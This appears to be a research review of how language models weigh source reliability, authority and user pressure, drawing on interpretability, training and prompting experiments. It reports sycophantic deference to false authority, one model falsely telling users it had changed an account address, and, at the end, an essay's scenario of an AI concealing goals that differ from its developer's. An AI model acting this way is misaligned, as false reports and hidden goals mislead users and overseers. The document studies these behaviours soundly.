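Tracing shows where information matters, and attribution estimates how each component pushes the answer. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the same activations, so researchers can calculate how much each one directly raises the probability of one answer over another. Pradhan and Goley did this in Qwen, comparing the first digit of the analyst's figure with that of the other sources' figures.

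When the analyst was alone, a suitable method shifted the components' contributions towards the analyst's figure, and an unsuitable one shifted them away from it. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones did not shift them away. MLPs contributed four to eight times as much as attention heads. The contributions correlated with the model's estimates at 0.98 in the advertising scenario and 0.88 in the disease scenario. A high correlation is partly expected, because the contributions together largely determine the model's preference between the two figures.

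The missing correction is consistent with the models' behaviour, but the method measures only each component's direct effect on the answer. A component can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what later components do. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that these indirect effects could partly compensate for the direct effects they measured.

### Changing single features

A single activation often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. *Brand-as-Memory* trained one on layer 20 with 28,672 features, only 32 of which could be active at once. One feature was active for the *New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the *Enquirer*, the *Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*.

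With so many features and so few outlets, some features would match credibility by chance, so the study changed individual features and measured the effect. Adding the low-credibility feature to the *New York Times* lowered its score by 3.63, and adding the high-credibility feature to the *Enquirer* raised its score by 1.62. Neither change reversed the model's answer. The low-credibility feature also lowered the scores of outlets not used to find it, at 61% of the original rate, so its effect isn't specific to the original outlets.

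These experiments show that artificially adding the features can affect the answer, but not that the model normally relies on these two features alone. *Brand-as-Memory* couldn't attribute the outlet's influence over the article's content to particular features, apparently because credibility was spread over many of them.

### Sources and users

Interpretability methods can also test whether a model represents trust in a source the same way it represents deference to a user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked trivia questions and attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. For each kind of endorsement, they averaged the activations with and without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction, a pattern of changes in the activations that goes with that endorsement.

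They then removed each direction while the model was answering. If h is a list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The table shows how many percentage points this changed the models' agreement with the wrong answer by.

| Model | Direction removed | Answer from the source | Answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
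| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the models' deference to the source in place. A developer who reduced only sycophancy might therefore leave a model just as easy to mislead with a false "verified" label. Deference to the source and agreement with the user aren't completely separate, since in OLMo removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

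Deleting a whole direction can disrupt more than the model's response to an endorsement. Kumar and Chopra therefore also shifted the activations at the endorsement along the difference between source and user, without changing the text. Shifting a source towards a user lowered agreement and removed 55% to 61% of the gap between them. Shifting a user towards a source raised agreement. This is stronger evidence than deletion that the difference affects agreement, because random damage would be unlikely to lower agreement in one case and raise it in the other.

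The source and user directions were nearly parallel, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A small difference in activations can therefore have a large effect on the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that activations largely overlapped for users who described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced, and concluded that models don't represent a user's expertise. That conclusion calls for caution, because largely overlapping activations could still contain a small difference that matters. However, the level of expertise also had little effect on agreement in the paper's tests, changing it by at most 4.4 points.

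*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* seems to contradict the idea of a general direction for trust. For each medical question, the study measured how a physician's hint changed the activations at the last position in a late layer. Adding this change to a run without the hint made the model choose the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of the cases in which the real hint had done so. Adding the average change over all questions worked in at most 7% of these cases. The study concludes that the signal is specific to each question.

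Adding a question's own change recreates the activations that the hint produced, so the first result is a case of activation patching. The average may have failed because the hints named different letters, so a change towards B on one question would partly cancel a change towards C on another. Kumar and Chopra mostly measured their directions at the endorsement rather than at the last position, which may be why an average worked for them.

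The same study claims that a physician's hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe's accuracy at identifying the correct letter fell from over 90% to about 5% after the hint, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But this result covers only questions where the model switched to the hinted letter, so the probe probably just detected the answer the model was about to give. In one example, the model still worked out all the correct lab values for a patient with diabetes, then chose an option that contradicted them. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) found a similar fall when several peers agreed on a wrong answer, but more cautiously calls it substitution.

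### Present, used and used for the right reason

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In Gemma 4 26B, Kumar and Chopra found a direction that indicated whether a source had endorsed an answer. Removing it only reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers from 58.7% to 55.8%. The model was clearly following the source, but apparently not through that direction. Similarly, a model can name the more accurate observer without relying on her.

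Patching, removing a direction and changing a feature can show that a model uses information, at least under the conditions of the experiment, but not that it uses the information for a good reason. For example, a suitable method is a good reason to trust an analyst, and Qwen's signal for a suitable method affects its estimates, but the same signal also counts in favor of an analyst whose numbers are impossible.

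Whether an outlet's identity is a good reason for an answer also depends on the question. *Brand-as-Memory* compared articles that cited named sources and public records with sensational versions of the same facts. A credible outlet with a sensational article scored 1.58, while a less credible outlet with a well-sourced article scored −1.00. The study describes this as the outlet's identity overriding the evidence, but the question was whether the screenshot showed a credible news source, and one badly sourced article doesn't make the *New York Times* an unreliable newspaper. When the question was whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the outlet made almost no difference. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have better tested for misplaced trust.

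Kumar and Chopra reduced agreement with wrong answers by removing a direction they had found using both right and wrong endorsements. They didn't test whether the models could still benefit from a source that was right. If the models couldn't, the intervention would have removed justified trust along with unjustified trust.

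## Where do these heuristics come from, and can they be made more discerning?

Researchers have produced trust heuristics in small models through training, which shows how such heuristics can arise but not how current models acquired theirs. Instructions can change these heuristics, but many instructions lower trust in good evidence as well as bad. Restating sources' track records and adding a rule for weighing them has worked better, at least in two models.

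### Learning which text to believe

Some training text, such as a Wikipedia article, helps a model predict many other documents, while a 4chan post usually helps with few. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model detects such differences and then learns more from text that looks reliable.

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight model, on facts about famous people after replacing the people's names with random strings. In the first stage, some documents were definitions that linked a string to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers that gave facts about that person, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition also carried one of two random strings as a tag. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with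 the unreliable tag never did. The model could learn this difference between the tags only by connecting separate documents.

In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings, with no questions. It later answered questions about these strings more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, since the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second.

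They also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy in the first stage. When the tags were uninformative, the model ignored them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore readily absorb the few errors of a source that is nearly always right, and someone could exploit this by building a good record before introducing false claims.

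Their main explanation involves gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. If a definition and a question about the same string push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity,

(g_d · g_q)/(‖g_d‖ ‖g_q‖),

where g_d and g_q are the gradients of the definition and the question. In models that had been through only the first stage, the similarity was already higher for new definitions with the reliable tag. Training on small batches of examples tends to favour parameters at which different gradients agree, and the effect did weaken as the batches got larger. But larger batches also made the model worse at answering questions in general, so this doesn't establish the cause.

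Another possibility is that the model stores reliable and unreliable definitions differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. While the model was answering a question, a linear probe couldn't detect which tag the relevant definition had carried, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag at that point. It might still retrieve only from where it stored the reliable definitions.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also cite a similar result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that models answered questions about useful training documents better when those documents began with a fixed string. However, when asked directly who a string referred to, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

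These experiments used artificial data and tested what a model learns in training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt instead, the effect did not occur. Implicit meta-learning might help explain why a model remembers more of what reliable publishers wrote, but it doesn't directly explain why a model favours a registry over a social media user when both are in its prompt.

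### Rewards for following suggestions

Guo and colleagues propose a cause that does apply to prompts. They found that a suggestion raises an answer's log-odds by a roughly constant amount (the exponential tilt), even when the suggestion comes from the user's dog. Suppose post-training rewards a model by R whenever it chooses the suggested answer, and applies a penalty of strength β for departing from its original probabilities. The model then does best by adding R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer, regardless of the question or the source.

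That result compares the model before and after training, on the same prompt with a suggestion. The experiments compared prompts with and without a suggestion, in a model that had already been trained. Guo and colleagues connect the two with an identity,

shift = A + B − C.

A is the suggestion's effect on the answer's log-odds before training. B is how much training changes the log-odds when the prompt contains the suggestion, and C is how much it changes them when the prompt doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer starts with log-odds of −1.0 without the suggestion and −0.5 with it, so A is 0.5. Training changes these values to −0.7 and 1.2, so C is 0.3 and B is 1.7. After training, the suggestion shifts the log-odds by 0.5 + 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.9, which is the difference between 1.2 and −0.7.

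Guo and colleagues didn't have copies of the tested models from before and during post-training, so they couldn't measure the three parts in them. Instead, they trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers. They taught it to respond correctly to two sources. A suggestion from the informative source raised the log-odds by 1, and one from the uninformative source left them unchanged. They then rewarded the model equally for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. At the optimum, B is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which multiplies the odds by more than five.

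After this training, the uninformative source substantially influenced the model's answers. The informative source still had more influence, because the reward had added to an existing effect. A model trained this way ranks its sources correctly but trusts both too much, just as the language models followed a professor more than a dog but followed both.

Every prompt in the reward stage contained a suggestion, but the stage also changed the model's answers to prompts without one, because the same parameters produce answers to both kinds of prompt. This drift, C, can explain why some questions are easy to sway whichever source makes the suggestion. The effects of the two sources had a correlation of about 0.8 across questions, which fell to 0.32 when Guo and colleagues removed the drift.

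The account explains only part of the behavior found in real models. At the optimum, B and C are the same for every source, so any difference between two sources has to come from A. If Qwen had responded correctly to stated accuracy before training, an equal reward would have preserved the full gap that Bayes' rule requires between good and bad sources. Qwen's gap was only about a quarter as large. Equal rewards could therefore make a model trust bad sources, but they wouldn't make it so insensitive to accuracy.

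Guo and colleagues say that their experiment identifies a possible cause but doesn't show that it is the actual one. The experiment also rewards agreement with every suggestion, right or wrong, which is a cruder rule than a developer is likely to choose deliberately. A weaker version of that rule could arise by accident if the people who rate answers tend to prefer agreement.

### What changes during post-training

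Pradhan and Goley obtained more direct evidence by testing OLMo 3 at several stages of its training, using the workplace threads in which an analyst's statistics could be valid or impossible. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then uses problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows differences in the Source Preference Index when no other source agreed with the analyst.

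| Stage | Full analysis over bare claim | Suitable over unsuitable method | Valid over impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference optimization | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley had suggested that models might learn to value the appearance of rigour from human preferences. The results for OLMo don't support this, because preference optimization reduced the influence of the analyst's presentation. Reinforcement learning increased that influence again and made the model better at distinguishing suitable from unsuitable methods. The model hardly distinguished valid from impossible statistics at any stage of training.

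One explanation, which Pradhan and Goley didn't test, is that nothing in training teaches a model to doubt a number. Statistics in published text are nearly always possible, and problems with checkable answers require a model to accept the numbers it is given. The earliest stage tested was supervised fine-tuning, so the tendency could have started there or in the original training on text. The test also covered only one family of models, OLMo.

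### Separating discernment from scepticism

A model can avoid accepting false claims by recognizing them or by rejecting nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes the two. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to seven models whose users disagreed with them.

The experiment used questions in subjects such as law, science and mathematics on which a model gave the same answer four times. The user then insisted on a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if the model had been wrong. When the model adopted the user's answer, it counted as a hit if the user was right and a false alarm if the user was wrong. The user never gave an argument, but only disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated herself or named a textbook.

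The theory assumes that a model gives in when its conviction that the user is right passes some threshold. Conviction varies from case to case but should be higher on average when the user is right. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The bias c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them, so a positive value means that the model is reluctant to give in. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

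d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1.

When users simply disagreed with GPT-6 Luna, it gave in 46.0% of the time if they were right and 4.0% if they were wrong. Since z(0.46) is −0.10 and z(0.04) is −1.75, d′ is 1.65 and c is 0.93. Basta and colleagues report 1.64 and 0.92, after a small correction that keeps the values finite when a rate is 0% or 100%.

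They then added an instruction, which they call evidence-gated revision, to the system prompt. It told the model to treat insistence or claimed expertise only as a reason to check its answer again, and to change the answer only if the check or a specific argument supported the change. GPT-6 Luna now gave in to 2.3% of wrong users and 24.0% of right ones. d′ fell to 1.27 and c rose to 1.34, so the model had become more stubborn and slightly less discerning, even though the instruction seems to have helped if you look only at the wrong users.

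The table shows this case and four others, with each pair giving the value before and after the instruction.

| Model and type of pressure | Gave in to wrong users | Gave in to right users | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, disagreement | 4.0% → 2.3% | 46.0% → 24.0% | 1.64 → 1.27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | 6.7% → 0.7% | 60.8% → 31.9% | 1.75 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, claimed expertise | 97.3% → 10.7% | 98.6% → 38.0% | 0.23 → 0.93 |
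| Llama 3.3 70B, textbook | 96.0% → 70.0% | 98.0% → 96.5% | 0.27 → 1.25 |
| Ministral 3 3B, claimed expertise | 62.0% → 78.0% | 87.6% → 86.7% | 0.84 → 0.33 |

Basta and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in discernment only for Llama. Part of the increase in its d′ is uncertain, because the measure is unreliable when a model gives in to nearly all users, right or wrong. But the improvement seems real in the textbook case. With a general warning not to simply agree with the user, Llama gave in to 89.3% of wrong users and 94.3% of right ones. With evidence-gated revision, it gave in to fewer wrong users and more right ones. However, the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so the improvement may only reflect Llama recognizing the real ones.

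Blanket scepticism can still help a very credulous model. Assuming that a model keeps its original answer when it doesn't give in, the instruction leads GPT-6 Luna to more right answers under simple disagreement only if fewer than about 7% of the users who disagree are right. It leads Llama to more right answers under claimed expertise as long as fewer than about 59% are right. A developer therefore needs to know how often users are right before deciding whether to make a model more sceptical.

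Without the instruction, the two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under all four types of pressure, while the three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. Naming a textbook did much more harm than insisting more forcefully. DeepSeek gave in to 55.3% of wrong users who simply disagreed and to 97.3% of those who named an invented textbook.

These values reflect how much chemistry a model knows as well as how well it judges its users. The user offered no argument, so a model could tell right challenges from wrong ones mainly by working through the question again. The right and wrong users also challenged the model on different questions, which may not have been equally difficult.

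### When the prompt supplies a reliable check

Basta and colleagues also tested the seven models as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, and the rules allowed this only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Without that confirmation, five of the models never made the change in 960 conversations each, whatever the user claimed. When the identity was confirmed, those five made the change in at least 98% of cases. Llama was one of them, although it had given up nearly all its right answers under pressure.

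The two smaller Ministral models did worse. Ministral 3B sometimes changed the address without confirmation, mainly when the user claimed to be an expert. Ministral 8B refused about half of the confirmed requests, and in 20% of them told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't.

The task is much easier than judging a disputed answer, because the prompt specifies which signal to trust and how to respond to it. All the conversations also came from one template. But the results suggest that a developer may benefit more from supplying a reliable check than from telling a model to be wary, and that how readily a model changes an answer poorly predicts what it will do when given a clear rule.

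### Telling a model to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tested three additions to the system prompt in the workplace threads. The first told the model to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources". The second told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the relevant tests, such as whether a reported precision was plausible for the sample size, and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. Pradhan and Goley call the checklist deliberately unrealistic because it requires knowing in advance what might be wrong.

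The general advice made little difference to trust in impossible statistics. The instruction to verify statistics lowered trust in impossible statistics in all six models, by 0.04 to 0.24 on the index, but it also lowered trust in valid ones. In Sonnet, valid statistics lost slightly more influence than impossible ones. The table shows the index before and after adding the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
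|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism. They count a prompt as successful if it lowers trust in impossible statistics but not in valid ones, and no prompt clearly did this in any model. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted the impossible statistics much less but also trusted the valid ones somewhat less. Qwen and OLMo trusted both more, perhaps because the analyst was the only source with numbers to check.

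The checklist still made all six models more discerning, because it widened the gap between their trust in valid statistics and their trust in impossible ones. In Opus, the gap grew from almost nothing to 0.22. The loss of trust in valid statistics isn't clearly a mistake, because nobody knows how much weight one analyst deserves when three other sources disagree. The checklist results show that models can use their knowledge of statistics while combining sources, if someone tells them exactly what to look for. Wu and colleagues' prompt about a speaker's incentives likewise had the most effect when it named the specific problem.

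### Restating the track record

Zhang and colleagues tried to make models use information already in the prompt. They reused their 500 scenarios in which two observers disagree, and gave three Qwen models five versions of each.

One version was the original, and another added irrelevant material of similar length to check whether extra text alone had an effect. The other three restated the relevant facts, including each observer's record. One used ordinary prose, one used a ledger organized by source and evidence, and one added a general principle for weighing evidence to the ledger. The principle was the same in every scenario and didn't indicate which answer to choose. The table shows how far swapping the observers' records changed the models' choices, in percentage points.

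| Version | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts restated in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting principle | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the records affect the models' answers, although the original prompt already contained those facts. Organizing the facts in a ledger added little. Adding the weighting principle produced the largest gains, 39.2 and 47.2 points over the ledger alone. Both models could already identify the better observer nearly every time, so they apparently needed to be told that the record should count.

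The changes also reduced the effect of text order, a bias unrelated to evidence. In the original version, order changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 41.8 points. Adding irrelevant material reduced this to 16.0 points, and restating the facts in prose reduced it to 6.6. Without the irrelevant version as a comparison, the whole improvement would have been credited to the restatement.

The principle did not work on every model or improve the use of every cue. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of swapping records never exceeded 0.6 points, but the principle made the model much more sensitive to whether reports came from independent evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, the principle reduced the influence of an event's time by 11.8 points compared with the ledger alone.

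Zhang and colleagues warn that relying more on a cue doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In these scenarios it probably would, because one observer's record was much better and everything else was equal. But the same principle would make a model easier to mislead if the record were forged or outdated. The method also requires someone to collect the records and restate them correctly.

### Training models to use track records

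Training could make a model use a source's record without a reminder in every prompt. Schuster and colleagues have already used training to reduce the undue weight a small model gave to repetition. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to rely on the peers that had been most reliable in the past.

Zhou and colleagues' method gives a model the history of its interactions with its peers and has it build an explicit profile of each one before it answers. The model can then follow a reliable peer when it is unsure, instead of judging each peer's reasoning from scratch. Reinforcement learning with additional rewards improved this further. With the method, Qwen 3-4B outperformed the much larger Qwen 3-30B, and frontier models reached nearly 100%. Models that judged their peers' reliability more accurately also tended to give better answers.

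Writing a profile first may help for the same reason that restating the facts helped in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, since it puts the record in front of the model just before it decides. The comparison with the larger model, Qwen 3-30B, doesn't show how much the training contributed. Qwen 3-30B did not see the histories, so it may have lost only because it had less information about which peers to trust.

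## What can these experiments show about how a model weighs reliability?

Experiments on trust record a model's answers, so any claim that the model follows a particular heuristic is an inference from those answers. Two studies of Qwen3.5-27B show how easily that inference can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping two observers' track records changed the model's choices by only 0.7 percentage points. Guan found that the model rated a new forecast 41.1 points more likely when the forecaster with the better record made it. Depending on which result a researcher saw, they would conclude that the model ignores track records or relies on them heavily.

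### One model, two results

The two tests differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Swapped observers | River forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two locations does the evidence support? | How likely is this forecast to be true? |
| Records | 7 of 8 right and 4 of 8 right | 18 of 20 right and 10 of 20 right |
| Claims | Two observers disagree | One forecaster makes a claim |
| Competing evidence | A trusted earlier record | None besides the river log |
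| Answer | One letter, with no explanation | A number from 0 to 100, after optional brief reasoning |

A single consistent reader could produce both results. Suppose a river forecast has a 50% chance of being true before anyone endorses it. Under Bayes' rule, its probability rises to 90% if the better forecaster endorses it and stays at 50% if the other one does. The difference is 40 points, about the same as Qwen's.

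In the reference binder scenario, one of the two observers agrees with the earlier trusted record. The observers' evidence is also imperfect. For example, a photograph may show only the first part of an identifying tag. Suppose a reader puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the binder hasn't moved. If the observer who is usually right agrees, the odds rise to 63 to 1, a probability of 98%. If that observer disagrees, they fall to 9 to 7, or 56%. Swapping the observers' track records changes this reader's probability by 42 points, but in both cases the reader still chooses the answer that the binder hasn't moved.

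This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that already gave the records full weight wouldn't be affected by seeing them again. Yet Zhang and colleagues greatly increased the records' influence on Qwen by restating the facts and adding a rule for weighing evidence. In a separate test on 300 scenarios, adding only the observers' exact scores raised the effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points, while adding irrelevant text raised it only to 1.0. The records therefore probably had little weight in the original prompt. In all these tests, the model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so that format alone doesn't make it ignore a record.

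Disagreement between the observers doesn't seem to be the cause either. In another part of the benchmark, where the two messages supported the same answer, giving both observers good records instead of chance-level ones still changed Qwen's choices by less than one point.

The best remaining explanation is that Qwen uses a record once someone has counted the successes. In the river test, Qwen could count them itself by writing a few words before it answered. When Guan asked for the count, its average count for the better forecaster was exactly 18. In the observer test, it couldn't write anything first, and when asked for both scores, it got them both right only 54.5% of the time. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also ran the model differently. Guan used a single online provider because a run that mixed several had given different results.

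Researchers could test this directly by crossing the two designs, asking the model for a single letter about the river and a rating from 0 to 100 about the binder, each with and without reasoning.

### Hints that work as instructions

When Guo and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 2B, a much smaller model, which answer the user's dog preferred, it wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition." It may have trusted the dog, or it may have read the hint as a request to choose that answer. Either would raise the probability of the suggested answer.

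Models moved away from an answer that the professor rejected, but a model that was only following orders would do the same. A negative hint therefore doesn't show whether a model is weighing the professor's reliability.

A better test varies the source's reliability and measures only the part of the effect that changes with it. When the stated accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, Qwen's log-odds shift rose by 2.41 and Gemma's by 0.38. If obedience adds the same amount at every accuracy, only these increases can reflect what the prompt said about the source. A matched swap also works because it cancels out any general tendency to obey.

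### Counting independent observations

Hundreds of answers to the same prompt are weak evidence of how a model would answer other prompts. When models gave their own judgments of the scientist's and the spiritual leader's statements, Guan had 301 ratings for each speaker from only two prompts. Sonnet and Qwen never changed their rating when a prompt was repeated.

Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with

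effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of ratings, m is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same prompt. With 301 ratings, about 150 per prompt and a correlation of 1, the effective number is 2. Even with a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 4. Guan left error bars off these results for this reason.

Repeated samples help estimate a model's probabilities on one question. Guo and colleagues needed 500 samples per question for these estimates, and they could generalize only because they had 800 questions.

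The uncertainty estimate should therefore come from differences between scenarios. Zhang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenarios. Adding the weighting rule raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect by 39.2 points, with an interval of 34.8 to 43.4. To check whether shared text templates mattered, they then resampled scenarios grouped by template, and the interval widened only slightly, to 33.9 to 44.5. Guan had just eight pairs of natural and spiritual claims in the village study, and checked that no single pair was responsible for the result. When Guan left out one pair at a time, Qwen's gap between natural and spiritual claims stayed between 13.6 and 19.8 points.

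### Floors and assigned personas

Floor effects were also a problem in another of Guan's experiments, adapted from a study of people by Davoodi and Lombrozo. Participants rated their confidence in a scientific or religious belief from 1 to 7. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief had described how it works as "unknown" or "a mystery". When the expert called it "a mystery", people's confidence fell by 1.13 points for scientific beliefs and 0.61 for religious ones.

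When models answered as themselves, their average initial confidence in the religious beliefs was between 2.10 and 3.38. Depending on the model, between 14% and 77% of these ratings were already 1 or 2. A small fall after the expert's reply could therefore mean either that the reply had little effect or that the rating was already too low to fall much further.

Guan avoided the floor effect by having models answer as particular participants, from descriptions of their backgrounds. The models' initial religious confidence was then between 5.08 and 5.49, close to the human average of 5.39. But after "a mystery" it changed by between −0.25 and +0.09 points, much less than in people. The models may apply a different standard to religious testimony, or they may treat a religious person's faith as unwavering. A persona that matches people's initial answers may not react to new information as they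 do.

As a simpler control, Guan asked three of the models for their confidence a second time without mentioning an expert. Their confidence changed by at most 0.13 points, so the larger falls in scientific confidence were responses to the expert.

The village study has the same trade-off, because telling models that they had always lived among spirits changed both the world and the person answering. Guan suggests separating the two. For example, a model could answer as an outsider reading about a village where spirits exist, or as a villager without being told that spirits exist.

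Converting ratings to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. Guan tried this after replacing every rating below 2% with 2% to avoid infinite values. A claim that rose from 0% to 2% would then seem not to have changed.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A model's written reasoning may omit the cue that changed its answer. Guo and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Reasoning that never mentions the professor is therefore poor evidence that the professor had no influence.

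Readers may also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a reason given in a trace affected the answer. SmolLM3 wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." That reasoning might explain its answer, or the model might have given the same answer without it. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how the final answers change when only the hint changes, and they use the traces as illustrations.

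Researchers could test a sentence by deleting it from the reasoning and letting the model continue from there many times. If the answers don't change, the sentence probably wasn't important, although the hint in the prompt may still have been important.

### Small models

Small models often fail to follow the answer format, which can make their results look more informative than they are. In the test with swapped records, Qwen3.5-4B had an effect of 8.6 points, more than ten times that of Qwen3.5-27B. But the smaller model gave usable answers to both versions in only 139 of 300 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true effect could be anywhere from −41.7 to 49.3 points, depending on how the model would have answered the rest.

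Experiments on small models also leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. A much smaller test than Guo and colleagues ran could check their main finding about stated accuracy in a large model. For example, testing 50 questions with 100 samples each for no hint, a source with 5% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy would take 15,000 samples, about 1% of the 1.6 million in the main experiment on Qwen. If shifts varied between questions about as much as they did in Qwen, the average would be accurate to within about 0.4. The gap between the two sources should be 5.89 under Bayes' rule and was 1.46 in Qwen, so the test would easily distinguish the two values.

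### Stated reliability is also testimony

Tests of stated reliability tell a model how reliable a source is, then measure how much the model trusts it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark they use applies only if the model accepts the description of the source. But a sentence saying that a predictor is right 5% of the time is itself testimony from whoever wrote the prompt. The experimenter therefore has to assume that the model trusts the prompt's writer, and collecting more samples doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

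Suppose a reader thinks that the description is true with probability t, and that otherwise the predictor is right with probability d. If the stated accuracy is r, the reader should treat the predictor as having an accuracy of

r′ = t × r + (1 − t) × d,

and with four possible answers the log-odds should shift by log(3r′/(1 − r′)). The table compares Qwen 3.5 2B with a reader for whom t is 0.16 and d is 0.95. These values roughly reproduce Qwen's shifts at 5% and 95%.

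| Stated accuracy | Full belief in the description | Doubting reader | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 3.07 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.51 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.23 | 4.41 |

The doubting reader matches Qwen fairly well, but Qwen may not have doubted the description. A small model might just pay little attention to the number, and obedience could produce a similar pattern. So these averages can't distinguish a model that misuses a source's accuracy from one that doesn't believe the experimenter. Either way, Qwen looks credulous, because the doubting reader assumes that a predictor it knows nothing about is right 95% of the time.

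Doubting the stated accuracies would also have been justified, because Guo and colleagues used the same suggested answers for all nine, so at most one could have been correct. A truthful version would choose the predictor's answers at random so that it was right as often as the prompt said.

Giving the model a source's track record doesn't solve the problem, because the experimenter writes the track record too. Chen's escape games come closer to solving it, because a model can check its partner's answers itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided the problem by using real news sites, whose reliability doesn't depend on anything in the prompt.

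Models accept some of what experimenters tell them. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly every time, even though the instructions called the case fictional. However, a model can accept a premise in a puzzle without believing it, and it might treat sources differently when it thinks its answer has consequences.

### Reasons to doubt the experimenter

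Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that future models could have good reason to distrust what people tell them, because developers control what a model sees and remembers and routinely test models with invented scenarios. The essay is about negotiation. If a company offered to pay an AI for revealing that its goals differed from the company's, the AI might refuse because it thought the offer was another test. The same suspicion could make a model in an experiment disregard what it is told about a source's accuracy.

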